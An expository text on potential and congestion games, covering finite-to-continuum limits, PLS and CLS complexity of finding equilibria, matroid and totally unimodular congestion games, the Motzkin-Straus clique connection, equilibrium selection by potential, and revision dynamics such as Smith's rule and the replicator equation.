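Sandholm connects finite potential games with identical agents to the continuum by writing an agent's payoff as the potential minus what the potential would be without that agent. In the example, removing one agent from A at (40, 60, 0) lowers P by 8, which is the payoff at A. As the agents become smaller, this difference per unit of mass approaches the slope of the potential, which is the payoff in the continuum.

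Rosenthal's sum approaches the continuum potential as we split the same total mass among more agents and weight each agent's term by the agent's mass. At (40, 60, 0) the potential is 1,211 with 100 agents, 1,219.1 with 1,000 and 1,219.91 with 10,000, and the limit is the continuum value, 1,220.

Payoffs depend on the slopes of the potential, and two functions can have close values but different slopes, as a fine staircase and a smooth ramp do. Sandholm therefore requires a further condition as well as convergence of the potentials' values. Between any two distributions, the gap between the rescaled finite potential and its limit must change by at most K times the distance between them, where K shrinks to zero as the number of agents N grows. In the example, the gap is (15a + 5b + 5c)/N, whose slopes do shrink to zero. Sandholm shows that under this condition the payoffs in the finite games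 converge to the payoffs in the continuum, uniformly over all distributions.

*Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* shows that in a sequence of growing games of this kind, the sets of equilibria converge to a single point if the limit game has only one equilibrium. The tie between two identical locations shows how several equilibria can merge. With three agents, the fuller location has two thirds of the population, and with 1,001 agents it has 501 of them, or 50.05 per cent.

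A game with a continuum of agents can also have equilibria that are not close to any equilibrium of its finite versions, such as the even split between the two messaging systems. Sandholm notes that every equilibrium of a finite potential game is a local maximiser of the potential, which is false for a continuum.

### PLS and CLS

Improving moves always lead to a pure equilibrium, but they may take a very long time. If the prices have fifty digits, the potential could rise by tiny amounts an enormous number of times before it reaches a maximum.

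Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis defined the class PLS, for polynomial local search, in 1988 to study problems like this. A problem belongs to PLS if polynomial-time algorithms can find a starting solution, compute the score of any solution, and either find a better neighbour of a solution or confirm that there is none. The task is to find a solution with no better neighbour. Finding a pure equilibrium in a game with Rosenthal's potential belongs to PLS if neighbouring distributions differ by one agent's choice and agents can compute their best choices in polynomial time. A PLS-complete problem is one into which every problem in PLS can be translated, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would make every problem in PLS solvable in polynomial time, but nobody knows one.

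Daskalakis and Papadimitriou introduced a smaller class, CLS (continuous local search), in 2011 for problems whose solutions vary continuously. A typical problem is to find a point that satisfies the KKT conditions for a smooth function, where one can follow the slope but may need a huge number of steps. Fearnley and colleagues proved in 2022 that CLS consists of exactly the problems in both PLS and PPAD, which contains the problem of finding Nash equilibria in general games. The hardest problems in CLS have no known polynomial-time algorithm either.

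### One location each, and matroids

Ieong and colleagues showed that when n agents each choose one of m locations, they reach an equilibrium after at most n²m best responses, meaning moves to the best location available. For 100 agents and three locations, this bound is 30,000 moves. It holds for any price functions, even if some agents are barred from some locations.

*On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games* (Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking, 2006) extended the result to agents who each need several resources, provided that each agent's options are the bases of a matroid. A matroid is a family of sets of resources. Any subset of a set in the family is also in the family, and if one set in the family is smaller than another, some resource from the larger set can be added to the smaller one without leaving the family. The largest sets, called bases, all have the same size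 r, the rank of the matroid. For example, a taxi driver who must work any five of the 21 shifts in a week picks a base of a matroid of rank 5.

The proof breaks any change of base into swaps of one resource for another. When an agent switches to a best response, no swap raises the price paid and at least one lowers it. Whether a swap helps depends only on which of two prices is higher, so we can replace every price by its rank in a sorted list of all nm possible prices. Rosenthal's potential is then a sum of at most nr ranks, each at most nm, and each such switch lowers the sum by at least one. So the agents reach an equilibrium after at most n²mr switches.

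If agents differ in how much crowding bothers them, some sequences of best responses never end. But *A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities* (2024) recounts that when each agent uses one location, a polynomial number of well-chosen best responses leads from any starting point to an equilibrium.

The matroid condition is also necessary for a guarantee of fast convergence based only on what each agent may choose. Without it, some agent can face a choice between one resource and two others, such as a direct road and a route made of two roads. The agent must then compare one price with a sum of prices, so the order of the individual prices no longer determines which choice is better. Ackermann and colleagues combine such choices into games where best responses can continue for exponentially many steps.

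Finding an equilibrium can still be easy in such games. When all drivers share an origin and a destination, there are starting points from which every sequence of best responses is exponentially long, but Fabrikant and colleagues give a fast algorithm that doesn't follow these responses. It replaces each road with n parallel lanes that hold one driver each. The lanes from S to X, for example, have delays of 2, 3 and 5. The algorithm then finds a minimum-cost flow, using the delays as costs. This flow fills the lanes with the smallest delays first, so its total delay equals Rosenthal's sum, and minimising that sum gives an equilibrium.

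*The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) studies perfect equilibria, a stricter kind of equilibrium that must survive a small chance that players choose by mistake. A sequence of better responses can take exponentially many steps to reach one, but the paper gives polynomial-time methods for games where all players have the same matroid or the same origin and destination.

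### Total unimodularity

The lanes work because a flow problem with whole-number data always has a whole-number solution. This is because the constraint matrix is totally unimodular, which means that every square submatrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1. At each corner of the polytope, the variables solve a square system of linear equations, and solving it involves dividing by a determinant. Here that determinant is 1 or −1, so if the right-hand sides are whole numbers, the solutions are too. If a linear programme has a solution, it has one at a corner of its polytope, so the flow problem has a solution in whole numbers.

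Other linear rules can lack this property. Suppose a driver can choose from three shifts but may work at most one of each pair. The matrix of these three rules has determinant 2, and at one corner of the polytope the driver works half of each shift.

In a totally unimodular congestion game, each player's choice is a list x of zeros and ones that satisfies Ax ≥ b, where A is totally unimodular and b is a list of whole numbers. *Totally Unimodular Congestion Games* (Del Pia, Ferris and Michini, 2018) gives the example of taxi drivers choosing shifts. Drivers can work at most one of the three shifts each day and must work at least five shifts a week, and earnings in a shift fall as more drivers work it. Each rule covers a run of consecutive shifts, which makes A totally unimodular.

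Del Pia and colleagues prove that if all N players have the same rules and prices never fall as use grows, a two-phase algorithm finds a pure equilibrium in strongly polynomial time.

The first phase decides how many players use each resource. If every player's choice satisfies Ax ≥ b, the totals z must satisfy Az ≥ Nb. As in the lane method, the algorithm gives each resource N places and assigns the kth place the resource's price at a load of k. The resulting linear programme has a matrix made of copies of A side by side, which is still totally unimodular, so the programme has a whole-number solution.

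The second phase divides the totals z among the players, one at a time. It finds a permitted choice s such that the remaining totals, z − s, could still be divided among N − 1 players if fractions were allowed. The polytope of such choices contains the average choice z/N, so it isn't empty. It is defined by a totally unimodular matrix, so it has a whole-number corner, which becomes one player's choice. The algorithm then repeats this step for the remaining players.

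For Ann, Bob and Carol, the first phase puts two drivers on each of roads S–X and X–T and one on each of S–Y and Y–T. The second phase splits these totals into two S–X–T journeys and one S–Y–T journey.

Kleer and Schäfer (2017), in *Potential function minimizers of combinatorial congestion games*, generalise the method and identify two properties that are enough for it to work. One is the integer decomposition property, which guarantees that whole-number totals can be split into permitted individual choices.

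Replacing each price p(k) with kp(k) − (k − 1)p(k − 1) turns Rosenthal's sum into the total cost. The two-phase algorithm can then minimise the total cost if kp(k), the total paid by k users, grows by at least as much with each extra user as with the one before. Without this condition, the problem is NP-hard.

### Different origins and destinations

The two-phase algorithm no longer works when drivers make different trips. The first phase would need separate totals for each trip, and the trips share the places on each road. The combined matrix is generally not totally unimodular, so the linear programme's solution may put half a driver on each of two routes. Fabrikant and colleagues prove that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete when trips differ. Del Pia and colleagues point out that the problem is hard even if all players have the same matrix A and differ only in b.

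The hardness proof is simplest for congestion games without a road network. It uses a problem in which each person must join one of two teams, and certain trios of people each carry their own penalty, incurred if all three are on the same team. Finding a division into teams where no one person can reduce the total penalty by switching is PLS-complete.

This becomes a congestion game with two resources for each trio, one for each team. A resource has no penalty with up to two users and the trio's penalty with three. A person who joins a team uses that team's resources for all their trios, so their total penalty is the sum of the penalties of those trios that are entirely on their team. A pure equilibrium is therefore a division into teams that no single person can improve by switching teams.

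The proof for road networks must reproduce this structure with roads and ensure that no driver takes an unintended route. Fabrikant and colleagues do this by giving some roads much longer delays than others. Ackermann and colleagues later found a simpler proof that also works when delays are linear.

In some road networks, certain drivers may not use certain roads. For example, trucks may be banned from narrow roads. Ackermann and Skopalik show in *Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria in Network Congestion Games* that finding a pure equilibrium under such rules is PLS-complete even with three drivers.

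The continuum version of the problem is easy because drivers can be divided. Fabrikant and colleagues cut each road into thin lanes with constant costs and solve the resulting linear programme. This gives an approximate equilibrium for any number of trips in time polynomial in the number of roads and the accuracy 1/ε, provided that delays do not rise too steeply. If every driver is a small part of the traffic and delays rise steadily, the bound of Cominetti and colleagues guarantees that the continuum loads are close to those in any equilibrium of the finite game. A planner who needs only the traffic on each road can then solve the continuum version instead of the hard problem with whole drivers.

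### Mixed equilibria on networks

A pure equilibrium is also a mixed equilibrium, so finding some mixed equilibrium can't be harder than finding a pure one. In September 2026, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan proved in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* that finding a mixed equilibrium is still CLS-complete, even if the delay on every road is proportional to the number of drivers. Babichenko and Rubinstein had proved CLS-completeness for general congestion games in 2021, but their proof didn't cover games where players choose routes through a network.

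With a continuum of drivers and the same delays, finding the equilibrium is a concave quadratic programme, which a computer can solve exactly in polynomial time. Two drivers on two identical roads show why whole drivers who randomise are different. Suppose a road takes one hour for one driver and two hours for two, and that the drivers take the first road with probabilities p and q. The expected value of Rosenthal's sum of delays is

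3 − p − q + 2pq.

The sum of delays is 2 if the drivers take different roads and 2.5 if each tosses a coin. The drivers can take different roads in two ways, and both are equilibria. The coin toss is also an equilibrium, because either road then takes an expected 1½ hours and neither driver can gain by switching. It lies halfway between the other two equilibria but has a higher sum of delays, so the sum isn't a convex function, and the potential, which is minus the sum, isn't concave.

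The formula contains the product pq but not p² or q². A driver's own probability of using a road doesn't add to the delay that driver experiences there, because the driver is either on the road or not. With a continuum of drivers, the area under the delay curve is proportional to the square of the total traffic, and these squares make the potential concave.

Quadratic functions without squared variables are called bilinear. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a KKT point of such a function, with every variable between 0 and 1, is CLS-complete. Fearnley and colleagues had already proved this for quadratic functions that may contain squares. The new proof replaces each variable with two copies and each square with the product of its copies. Because the copies may take different values, the proof also adds a second local search problem and a set of control variables. If some control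 variable is strictly between 0 and 1, the two copies agree and give a solution to the original problem. If every control variable is 0 or 1, the controls solve the second problem, and from that one can compute a solution to the original.

They then turn the bilinear function into a game on a graph, in which any two neighbours receive the same payoff from their interaction, and finally turn that game into a road network.

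### Batteries that share a market

Games with finitely many players can also have a strictly concave potential if each player can split their choice among the options. Jiang, Nie and Skoulakis (2026), in *The Welfare Gap of Strategic Storage*, study n identical batteries that buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. The price rises linearly with net demand, which is demand minus what the batteries supply. Each battery is large enough to affect the price, and its owner chooses a schedule to maximise revenue.

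Let D(t) be demand, Bᵢ(t) the amount that battery i supplies at time t (negative when it charges), and S(t) the total supply of all the batteries. Leaving out a constant factor, the potential is the expected daily total of

D(t)S(t) − ½S(t)² − ½(B₁(t)² + … + Bₙ(t)²).

The last term makes the potential strictly concave, so there is only one equilibrium, and all batteries follow the same schedule. This remains true if demand is random and the batteries have limits on power, capacity and speed of adjustment, because those limits define a convex set.

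The first two terms are proportional to the reduction in the cost of generating electricity, which a planner would maximise. The last term appears because a battery that sells more lowers the price of everything it sells, so its owner holds some energy back. Without limits on the batteries, a planner would level demand completely, while the n owners together remove only a share n/(n + 1) of the variation. The cost of the variation is proportional to its square, so the owners achieve a share 1 − 1/(n + 1)² of the possible saving. The ratio of the best saving to the saving in equilibrium is therefore

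(n + 1)²/(n(n + 2)).

Jiang and colleagues prove that this is the worst case for any demand and any convex limits on the batteries. The ratio is 4/3 for one battery, 9/8 for two and about 1.008 for ten.

As the number of batteries grows, each supplies a smaller part of the total, so the last term of the potential shrinks towards zero, leaving the planner's objective. Battery owners become efficient as their shares shrink because the market price equals the cost of generating one more unit, whereas selfish drivers stay inefficient however many there are.

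The ratio depends on prices being linear. Jiang and colleagues show that it can be arbitrarily large for a single battery when the price can follow any increasing convex curve. The ratio is at most 2 if the price is proportional to a power of net demand, demand has only two levels, and the battery has no limits.

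## When the potential is not concave

The fast methods for a continuum of agents all rely on a concave potential, but the potential can stop being concave when agents benefit from others choosing the same option. Shops in the same street draw customers for one another, and a file format becomes more useful as more people can open it. The payoff of such an option rises with its load, so the potential curves upwards in that load.

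### Company in the three-location example

Suppose location C becomes a shopping street, where the payoff is 4 + 0.2c instead of 4 − 0.1c. The potential is now

f(a, b, c) = 20a − 0.15a² + 14b − 0.05b² + 4c + 0.1c²,

and the game has three equilibria.

| Distribution | Payoffs at A, B, C | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| (40, 60, 0) | 8, 8, 4 | 1,220 |
| (32, 36, 32) | 10.4, 10.4, 10.4 | 1,156 |
| (0, 0, 100) | 20, 14, 24 | 1,400 |

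The old equilibrium is still an equilibrium because the payoff on an empty street is only 4. It is a local maximiser of the potential, and so is (0, 0, 100). The equilibrium between them is not, because if a few more agents went to C, C would become the best location.

An algorithm that only ever increases the potential will stop if it reaches (40, 60, 0). The KKT conditions hold there and the Frank-Wolfe gap is zero, although every agent would get three times the payoff at (0, 0, 100). The allowed distributions still form the same triangle, but having simple linear constraints does not prevent this.

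Agents could get from the first equilibrium to the last only by moving in large numbers. If c agents go to C and the rest split so that A and B have equal payoffs, the payoff is 8 + 0.075c at A and B and 4 + 0.2c at C. With fewer than 32 agents at C, the payoff there is lower, so nobody wants to join them.

The potential stays concave if the gain from company at C is below 0.075 per agent, the same limit found earlier for a falling price at B. At 0.1 per agent the potential is no longer concave, but (40, 60, 0) is still the only equilibrium.

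### Seven equilibria

In Sandholm's game with payoffs x₁, 2x₂ and 3x₃, mentioned earlier for its seven equilibria, the payoff to each option rises with the share of agents who choose it. The options can represent technical standards. Agents meet in random pairs, and each receives i if both use standard i, or nothing if their standards differ. The potential is ½(x₁² + 2x₂² + 3x₃²), which is convex.

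An unused standard gives a payoff of zero, so any set of standards can be in use at an equilibrium, as long as all those in the set give the same payoff. Their shares must then be in proportion to the corresponding numbers among 1, ½ and ⅓.

| Standards in use | Distribution | Payoff to each agent | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 1.5 |
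| 1 and 2 | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 and 3 | (3/4, 0, 1/4) | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 3/5, 2/5) | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| All | (6/11, 3/11, 2/11) | 0.55 | 0.27 |

When several standards are in use at an equilibrium and a few agents switch from one to another, the standard they join becomes better than the one they left. The potential therefore rises whichever way they switch, so the only local maximisers are the distributions in which everyone uses the same standard. But the split between standards 2 and 3 has a higher potential than the distribution with everyone on standard 1.

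With fifty standards of this kind there would be more than a quadrillion equilibria and fifty local maximisers. The best equilibrium would still be easy to find, because it is the one where everyone uses the standard with the highest number. The difficult games are those in which the value of an option depends on which other options people choose.

### Any equilibrium: a quadratic over a simplex

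Suppose that when an agent using option i meets an agent using option j, both receive aᵢⱼ. With a population of mass 1, the payoff of option i is aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ. Because both agents receive the same amount, aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ, so externality symmetry holds and the potential is half the average payoff. Sandholm notes that population geneticists use the same model, since two genes in one organism share its fate.

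Finding an equilibrium of such a game is the same problem as finding a KKT point of a quadratic function over a simplex, the set of all distributions of a fixed mass over n options (a triangle when n = 3). *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* (Ghosh and Hollender, 2024) proves that this problem is CLS-complete even over this simple set, so it has no known polynomial-time algorithm.

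The result is for two players who receive the same payoff and must both choose at random with the same probabilities. If their probabilities could differ, the problem would be easy, because the players could find the largest aᵢⱼ and one could choose i and the other j. A population of identical agents can't do this. For example, if two agents who meet each get 1 when they do different jobs and 0 otherwise, a fixed pair can agree on who does which job and always get 1. Agents who meet strangers can do no better than split evenly between the two jobs, which gives each an average of ½.

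Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) build on this theorem in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*. They show that the problem is also CLS-complete for two teammates who can choose differently but face an opponent. Their proof uses the opponent to force the teammates to choose alike.

Ghosh and Hollender's proof starts from the CLS-complete problem of Fearnley and colleagues, which is to find a KKT point of a quadratic function g(x₁, …, xₙ) whose variables lie between 0 and 1. On a simplex, nothing keeps a single variable below 1. The proof therefore gives each xᵢ a partner yᵢ, adds one spare variable z, fixes the total of all the variables at 2n, and maximises

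g(x) − ½K[(x₁ + y₁ − 1)² + … + (xₙ + yₙ − 1)²]

for some large number K. The penalty pushes each pair towards a total of 1.

We can treat each variable as a location and the potential's slope in that variable as the payoff there. The spare location z always has payoff 0. If any pair had a total of 2 or more, the penalty would make its payoffs very negative and agents would leave for z. So in equilibrium every pair has a total below 2, some agents are at z, and every occupied location has payoff 0. There are then two cases for each pair.

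- If yᵢ is in use, its payoff must be 0, which requires xᵢ + yᵢ = 1. The penalty then has no effect on xᵢ, so the slope of g in xᵢ is 0 if xᵢ is in use and at most 0 if it is empty. These are the KKT conditions for a variable between 0 and 1.
- If yᵢ is empty, xᵢ must be at least 1, and the penalty exactly cancels the slope of g. That slope is therefore at least 0, as the KKT conditions require for a variable at its upper limit. The excess over 1 is the slope divided by K, which is tiny, so we can round xᵢ down to 1.

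For example, take g(x) = x with one variable and K = 100. The maximum with x between 0 and 1 is at x = 1. The new problem has its equilibrium at x = 1.01, y = 0 and z = 0.99, and rounding x to 1 gives the right answer.

The theorem applies when the required accuracy is part of the input and can be extremely fine. Ghosh and Hollender point out that if the error only has to be as small as one over a polynomial in the size of the game, following the slope of the potential is fast enough. For example, if all the aᵢⱼ are between 0 and 1 and the current gap is g, the best Frank-Wolfe step raises the potential by at least g²/4. The potential can't exceed ½, so the method reaches a gap of ε or less within 2/ε² steps. The bound is 20,000 steps for an error of 0.01 and 2 × 10²⁰ steps for an error of 10⁻¹⁰.

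### The best equilibrium: Motzkin and Straus

Finding the equilibrium with the highest potential is harder than finding any equilibrium. Suppose people settle in four villages and then meet one another at random. Roads join villages 1, 2 and 3 to each other, forming a triangle, and one more road joins village 4 to village 3. A meeting is worth 1 to both people if a road joins their villages, and nothing otherwise, even if they live in the same village. The average payoff is then

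2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄).

If a quarter of the people live in each village, the average is 0.5. No road joins villages 1 and 4, so the formula doesn't contain the product x₁x₄, and moving people from one to the other changes the average at a constant rate. Moving everyone to the better of the two therefore never lowers the average. Moving the people of village 4 to village 1 raises it to 0.625, and then spreading the population evenly over the triangle raises it to 0.667, which is the maximum.

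The same steps work on any network. Whenever two inhabited villages have no road between them, we can empty one without lowering the average payoff. Repeating this leaves people only in a clique, a set of villages in which roads join every pair. Within a clique of k villages, the average is highest when the population is evenly spread, and a share 1 − 1/k of meetings is then between different villages. The highest possible average payoff is thus 1 − 1/k, where k is the size of the largest clique. Motzkin and Straus proved this in 1965, and the lecture notes *Lecture 4* (2016) give the proof by moving people between villages.

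Computing the highest average payoff would therefore give the size of the largest clique, which is NP-hard to find. The average payoff is twice the potential, so maximising the potential is also NP-hard, even when the feasible set is a simplex and every payoff is 0 or 1.

Finding the maximum remains hard even if we allow a small error. The best averages for cliques of 100 and 99 villages differ by about 0.0001, and in general the difference shrinks only like 1/k² for cliques of size k. An algorithm that found the maximum to within a polynomially small error would therefore solve the clique problem. Simple gradient steps can find an arbitrary equilibrium to that accuracy.

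The function in the theorem can have maximisers that don't correspond to a clique. *On Generalized KKT Points for the Motzkin-Straus Program* (Beretta, Torcinovich and Pelillo, 2023) calls these spurious solutions. For example, if three villages lie along one road, the function is maximised when half the people live in the middle village, however the other half split between the ends, and most of these splits don't correspond to a clique. Bomze removed the spurious solutions by adding a term to the function, which in the village story makes a meeting between people from the same village worth ½. The four villages then have exactly three equilibria.

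| Distribution | Payoffs at villages 1 to 4 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) | 0.83, 0.83, 0.83, 0.33 | 0.83 |
| (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (1/12, 1/12, 7/12, 1/4) | 0.71 at all four | 0.71 |

People in villages 3 and 4 have no reason to leave, although the triangle would be better for everyone. Miri, Emami and Wang (2026), in *Standard Quadratic Formulations of Many NP Problems*, give a full proof that, in general, the local maximisers are the even splits over cliques that no further village can join, and the global maximisers are the even splits over the largest cliques.

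The number of local maximisers can grow exponentially. Suppose there are 60 villages in 20 groups of three, with a road between any two villages in different groups. Choosing one village from each group gives a clique, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, local maximisers. They are all equally good in this network, but in other networks a few may be much better than the rest.

Miri and colleagues use the construction to write many other hard problems as quadratics over a simplex. For example, to colour a map of ten regions with three colours so that neighbours differ, one makes 30 options, one for each pair of region and colour. Two options are joined if they concern different regions and don't give neighbouring regions the same colour. The best distribution uses ten options if the map can be coloured this way, and fewer if it can't.

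It can even be hard to tell whether a given equilibrium is a local maximiser. *A General Regularized Continuous Formulation for the Maximum Clique Problem* (2017) recalls that this check is NP-hard for quadratic functions in general. The check is easy in the version with Bomze's term, because one only has to look for a village that could join the clique.

### Selecting by potential

A model with several equilibria doesn't predict which one will occur. The usual proposal for potential games is to pick the global maximiser of the potential, on the grounds that a population whose members sometimes make mistakes will spend nearly all its time there in the long run.

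Suppose N agents revise their choices one at a time and follow the logit rule, which makes the probability of choosing location j proportional to e^(Fⱼ/η). The number η measures the noise. When η is 1, an agent is about 55 times less likely to choose a location that pays 4 less. An agent's gain from a move equals the change in Rosenthal's potential P, so the odds of a move against its reverse depend only on that change. In the long run, the population is at the distribution (n₁, …, nₖ) for a share of the time proportional to

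N!/(n₁! n₂! … nₖ!) × e^(P/η).

The first factor is the number of ways to assign the agents to the locations. It doesn't depend on the noise η, so as η shrinks the second factor dominates and the process spends almost all its time at the distribution with the highest potential. A distribution is stochastically stable if the share of time the process spends there does not go to zero as the noise vanishes.

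In the example with the shopping street and 100 whole agents, P is 1,410 when everyone is at C and 1,211 at (40, 60, 0). More than 10²⁸ assignments of agents produce (40, 60, 0), while only one puts everyone at C. With η = 1, the population is still entirely at C about 10⁵⁸ times as often as it is at (40, 60, 0).

The selected equilibrium need not be the one agents would prefer. Suppose each agent can work alone for a payoff of 7 or join a shared system that pays 10s, where s is the share of agents using it. Everyone gets 10 if all join and 7 if nobody does. The potential is 5s² − 7s, which is 0 when nobody joins and −2 when everyone joins. The selection rule therefore picks the equilibrium where everyone works alone.

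Counting mistakes gives the same result. When everyone uses the shared system, 30 per cent of the agents must leave by mistake before the rest want to leave, whereas moving everyone from working alone to the shared system takes mistakes by 70 per cent. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) proved that when mistakes are rare and the population is large, agents in such a two-option game spend almost all their time in the long run at the risk-dominant equilibrium. There, everyone chooses the option that pays more when the population is split equally. In the example that option is working alone, which pays 7 against 5.

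### Shops in a city

Harris and Wilson's 1978 model of retail districts illustrates selection by potential. A city has several zones, and the shoppers of zone j have a fixed amount Qⱼ to spend. The share they spend in zone i is proportional to xᵢᵅφⱼᵢ, where xᵢ is the mass of retailers in zone i, φⱼᵢ falls as the journey from j to i gets more expensive, and α measures how strongly larger districts attract shoppers. The retailers in a zone share its revenue equally, and each pays a fixed cost κ.

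Osawa, Akamatsu and Kogure (2020), in *Stochastic Stability of Agglomeration Patterns in an Urban Retail Model*, show that this is a potential game with

f(x) = (1/α) Σⱼ Qⱼ ln(Σₖ xₖᵅφⱼₖ) − κ Σₖ xₖ.

If α is between 0 and 1, the potential is strictly concave and there is only one equilibrium. Doubling the shops in a zone then makes it less than twice as attractive, so each shop there draws fewer customers. If α is greater than 1, a lone shop in an empty zone attracts almost nobody, and any zone can hold all the retailers in equilibrium. Osawa and colleagues cite an estimate of α = 1.18 for London, which is in the range with several equilibria.

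With two identical zones and α = 1.2, an even split of retailers is a local maximiser if shoppers spend less than about 30 per cent of their money outside their own zone when the zones are equally large. It is the global maximiser only if that share is below about 25 per cent. Above 25 per cent, the rule of choosing the global maximiser puts all the shops in one zone, even though an even split could persist up to about 30 per cent.

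Osawa and colleagues also study a grid of 36 zones whose opposite edges join, so that no zone is more central than another. They list 83 patterns in which all the shopping districts have the same size. When α is 1.2 and travel is expensive, all 83 can be local maximisers at once. Only eight of them ever have the highest potential as travel gets cheaper, and these have 36, 18, 12, 8, 6, 4, 2 and finally 1 district. When α is 2.5, the patterns with 18 and 12 districts are no longer in this sequence. Cheaper travel and a stronger pull of large districts both lead to fewer, larger districts.

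In this model the selected equilibrium is also the best one for shoppers. Retailers make no profit in any equilibrium, and the differences in potential between equilibria match the differences in how easily shoppers can reach the shops. However, Osawa and colleagues compare only the patterns on their list. They expect that including patterns with districts of unequal size would not change the results, but they don't prove it.

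### Objections to the rule

The result depends on how often agents make mistakes in each situation. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, proved that if the rate of mistakes can vary with the current distribution, then for any outcome that could persist without mistakes, some choice of rates will select it. In the example with the shared system, suppose agents make mistakes with a small probability ε when everyone works alone and ε³ when everyone shares. The probability of leaving the shared system is then roughly (ε³)^(0.3N) = ε^(0.9N). The probability of leaving the equilibrium where everyone works alone is roughly ε^(0.7N), which is larger, so the population ends up sharing.

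One reply is that mistakes are not arbitrary, because people take more care when an error would lose them more. An agent who errs when everyone works alone loses 7, while one who errs when everyone shares loses only 3. Mistakes should therefore be rarer when everyone works alone, which favours the equilibrium that the rule already selects. Van Damme and Weibull modelled mistakes this way in 1998, with agents weighing the loss from a mistake against the effort of being careful. Kolstad, in *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, argues that their result comes from agents' attention to losses and not from the effort of being careful.

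Another reply applies when agents deal only with their neighbours. Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi prove in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations* that in such games the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected for any pattern of mistake rates, if the population is large enough. Suppose the agents stand in a circle and s is the share of an agent's two neighbours who use the shared system. An agent with one neighbour of each kind gets 5 from sharing and 7 from working alone. If two adjacent agents stop sharing by mistake, their neighbours stop too, and so on round the whole circle. No small group can make sharing spread in the same way.

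Selection also depends on how agents revise their choices. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, show that the logit rule can fail to select the maximiser when the potential doesn't reproduce agents' gains exactly. In the earlier example with cars and lorries, we had to multiply the lorry drivers' payoffs by three to get a potential. This doesn't change how the drivers rank their options, but the logit rule also uses the sizes of the payoff differences. *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (2015) recalls that if several agents can revise at the same moment, the selected distributions may not even be equilibria.

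Agents' attitude to risk can also change which equilibrium the population reaches. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) describes this attitude with a single number. When the number is on one side of a threshold, the population settles on the option with the better worst case, which in the example is working alone, and otherwise it settles on the equilibrium with the higher payoff.

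Even where the rule correctly predicts the long run, agents may not reach the predicted outcome in any realistic time. If each of the 100 agents in the shopping-street example went to C by mistake with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance that 32 of them did so at once would be about one in 10³⁸, and fewer than 32 would not be enough to attract the others. The clique problem suggests that long waits are unavoidable in some games. A computer can simulate agents who revise with occasional mistakes, so if they always reached the highest potential quickly, the simulation would solve an NP-hard problem quickly.

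## Whether agents reach the predicted distribution

The long waits described in the last section are for reaching the equilibrium with the highest potential. Agents can reach some equilibrium much more easily, even without knowing that a potential exists, as long as they reconsider their choices now and then and move, on the whole, towards better payoffs.

### Rules for switching

Sandholm assumes that agents reconsider their strategies only occasionally and that, when they do, they respond to current payoffs without forecasting what others will do. These assumptions support each other, because current payoffs are a good guide only if few other agents are about to switch strategies.

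Smith proposed a rule of this kind for drivers in 1984. An agent who reconsiders picks another location at random and, if its payoff is higher, switches with a probability proportional to the gain. At the even split (50, 50, 0) in the three-location example, where the payoff is 5 at A and 9 at B, some agents at A move to B, nobody leaves B, and the flow weakens as the payoffs get closer. The agents don't overshoot to (0, 100, 0), because each one responds to payoffs that earlier moves have already changed.

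For any such rule, let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which an agent at location i switches to j. The load of location i then changes at the rate of arrivals minus departures:

ẋᵢ = Σⱼ xⱼrⱼᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ,

where the dot denotes the rate of change over time. With finitely many agents the path is partly random, but Kurtz proved in 1970 that in a large population nearly every path stays close to the solution of this equation for any fixed length of time. Over unlimited time, rare runs of mistakes can still carry the population elsewhere, and stochastic stability depends on those runs.

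### Positive correlation

A rule satisfies positive correlation if locations with higher payoffs tend to grow faster:

ẋ₁F₁(x) + … + ẋₙFₙ(x) > 0 whenever the distribution is changing.

The growth rates add up to zero, so this sum is n times the covariance between growth and payoff across the n locations. The condition can hold even when some agents move to a location with a lower payoff. Suppose that at (50, 50, 0), where the payoffs at A, B and C are 5, 9 and 4, ten agents an hour move from A to B and two an hour move by mistake from B to C. The loads then change by −10, +8 and +2 an hour, and the sum is (−10 × 5) + (8 × 9) + (2 × 4) = 30.

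In a potential game, this condition makes the potential f rise as long as the distribution is changing. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate ẋ₁ ∂f/∂x₁ + … + ẋₙ ∂f/∂xₙ. The partial derivatives of f are the payoffs, so this rate is the sum in the definition, which the condition requires to be positive.

Smith's rule satisfies the condition because everyone who switches gains. Always moving to the best location and copying people who are doing better also satisfy it. A driver who uses Smith's rule needs to know only two travel times, while some other rules require the average payoff of the whole population, which agents could hardly know unless a planner announced it.

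The population moves toward higher potential even when this lowers the total payoff, as it does when the distribution shifts from (30, 60, 10) to (40, 60, 0).

### Where movement stops

Positive correlation guarantees that a population at an equilibrium stays there. By the frozen-payoff test, no shift away from an equilibrium raises the total payoff at current payoffs, so the sum in the definition can't be positive, as it would have to be if the distribution were changing. But positive correlation also allows the population to stop at a distribution that isn't an equilibrium. Sandholm rules this out with a second condition, noncomplacency.

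Imitation fails the second condition. Suppose an agent who reconsiders meets another agent at random and, if the other agent's payoff is higher, copies their location with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. The percentage growth rate of each location's load is then proportional to its payoff minus the average payoff. This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to model natural selection. Under this equation, an empty location stays empty because there is nobody there to copy.

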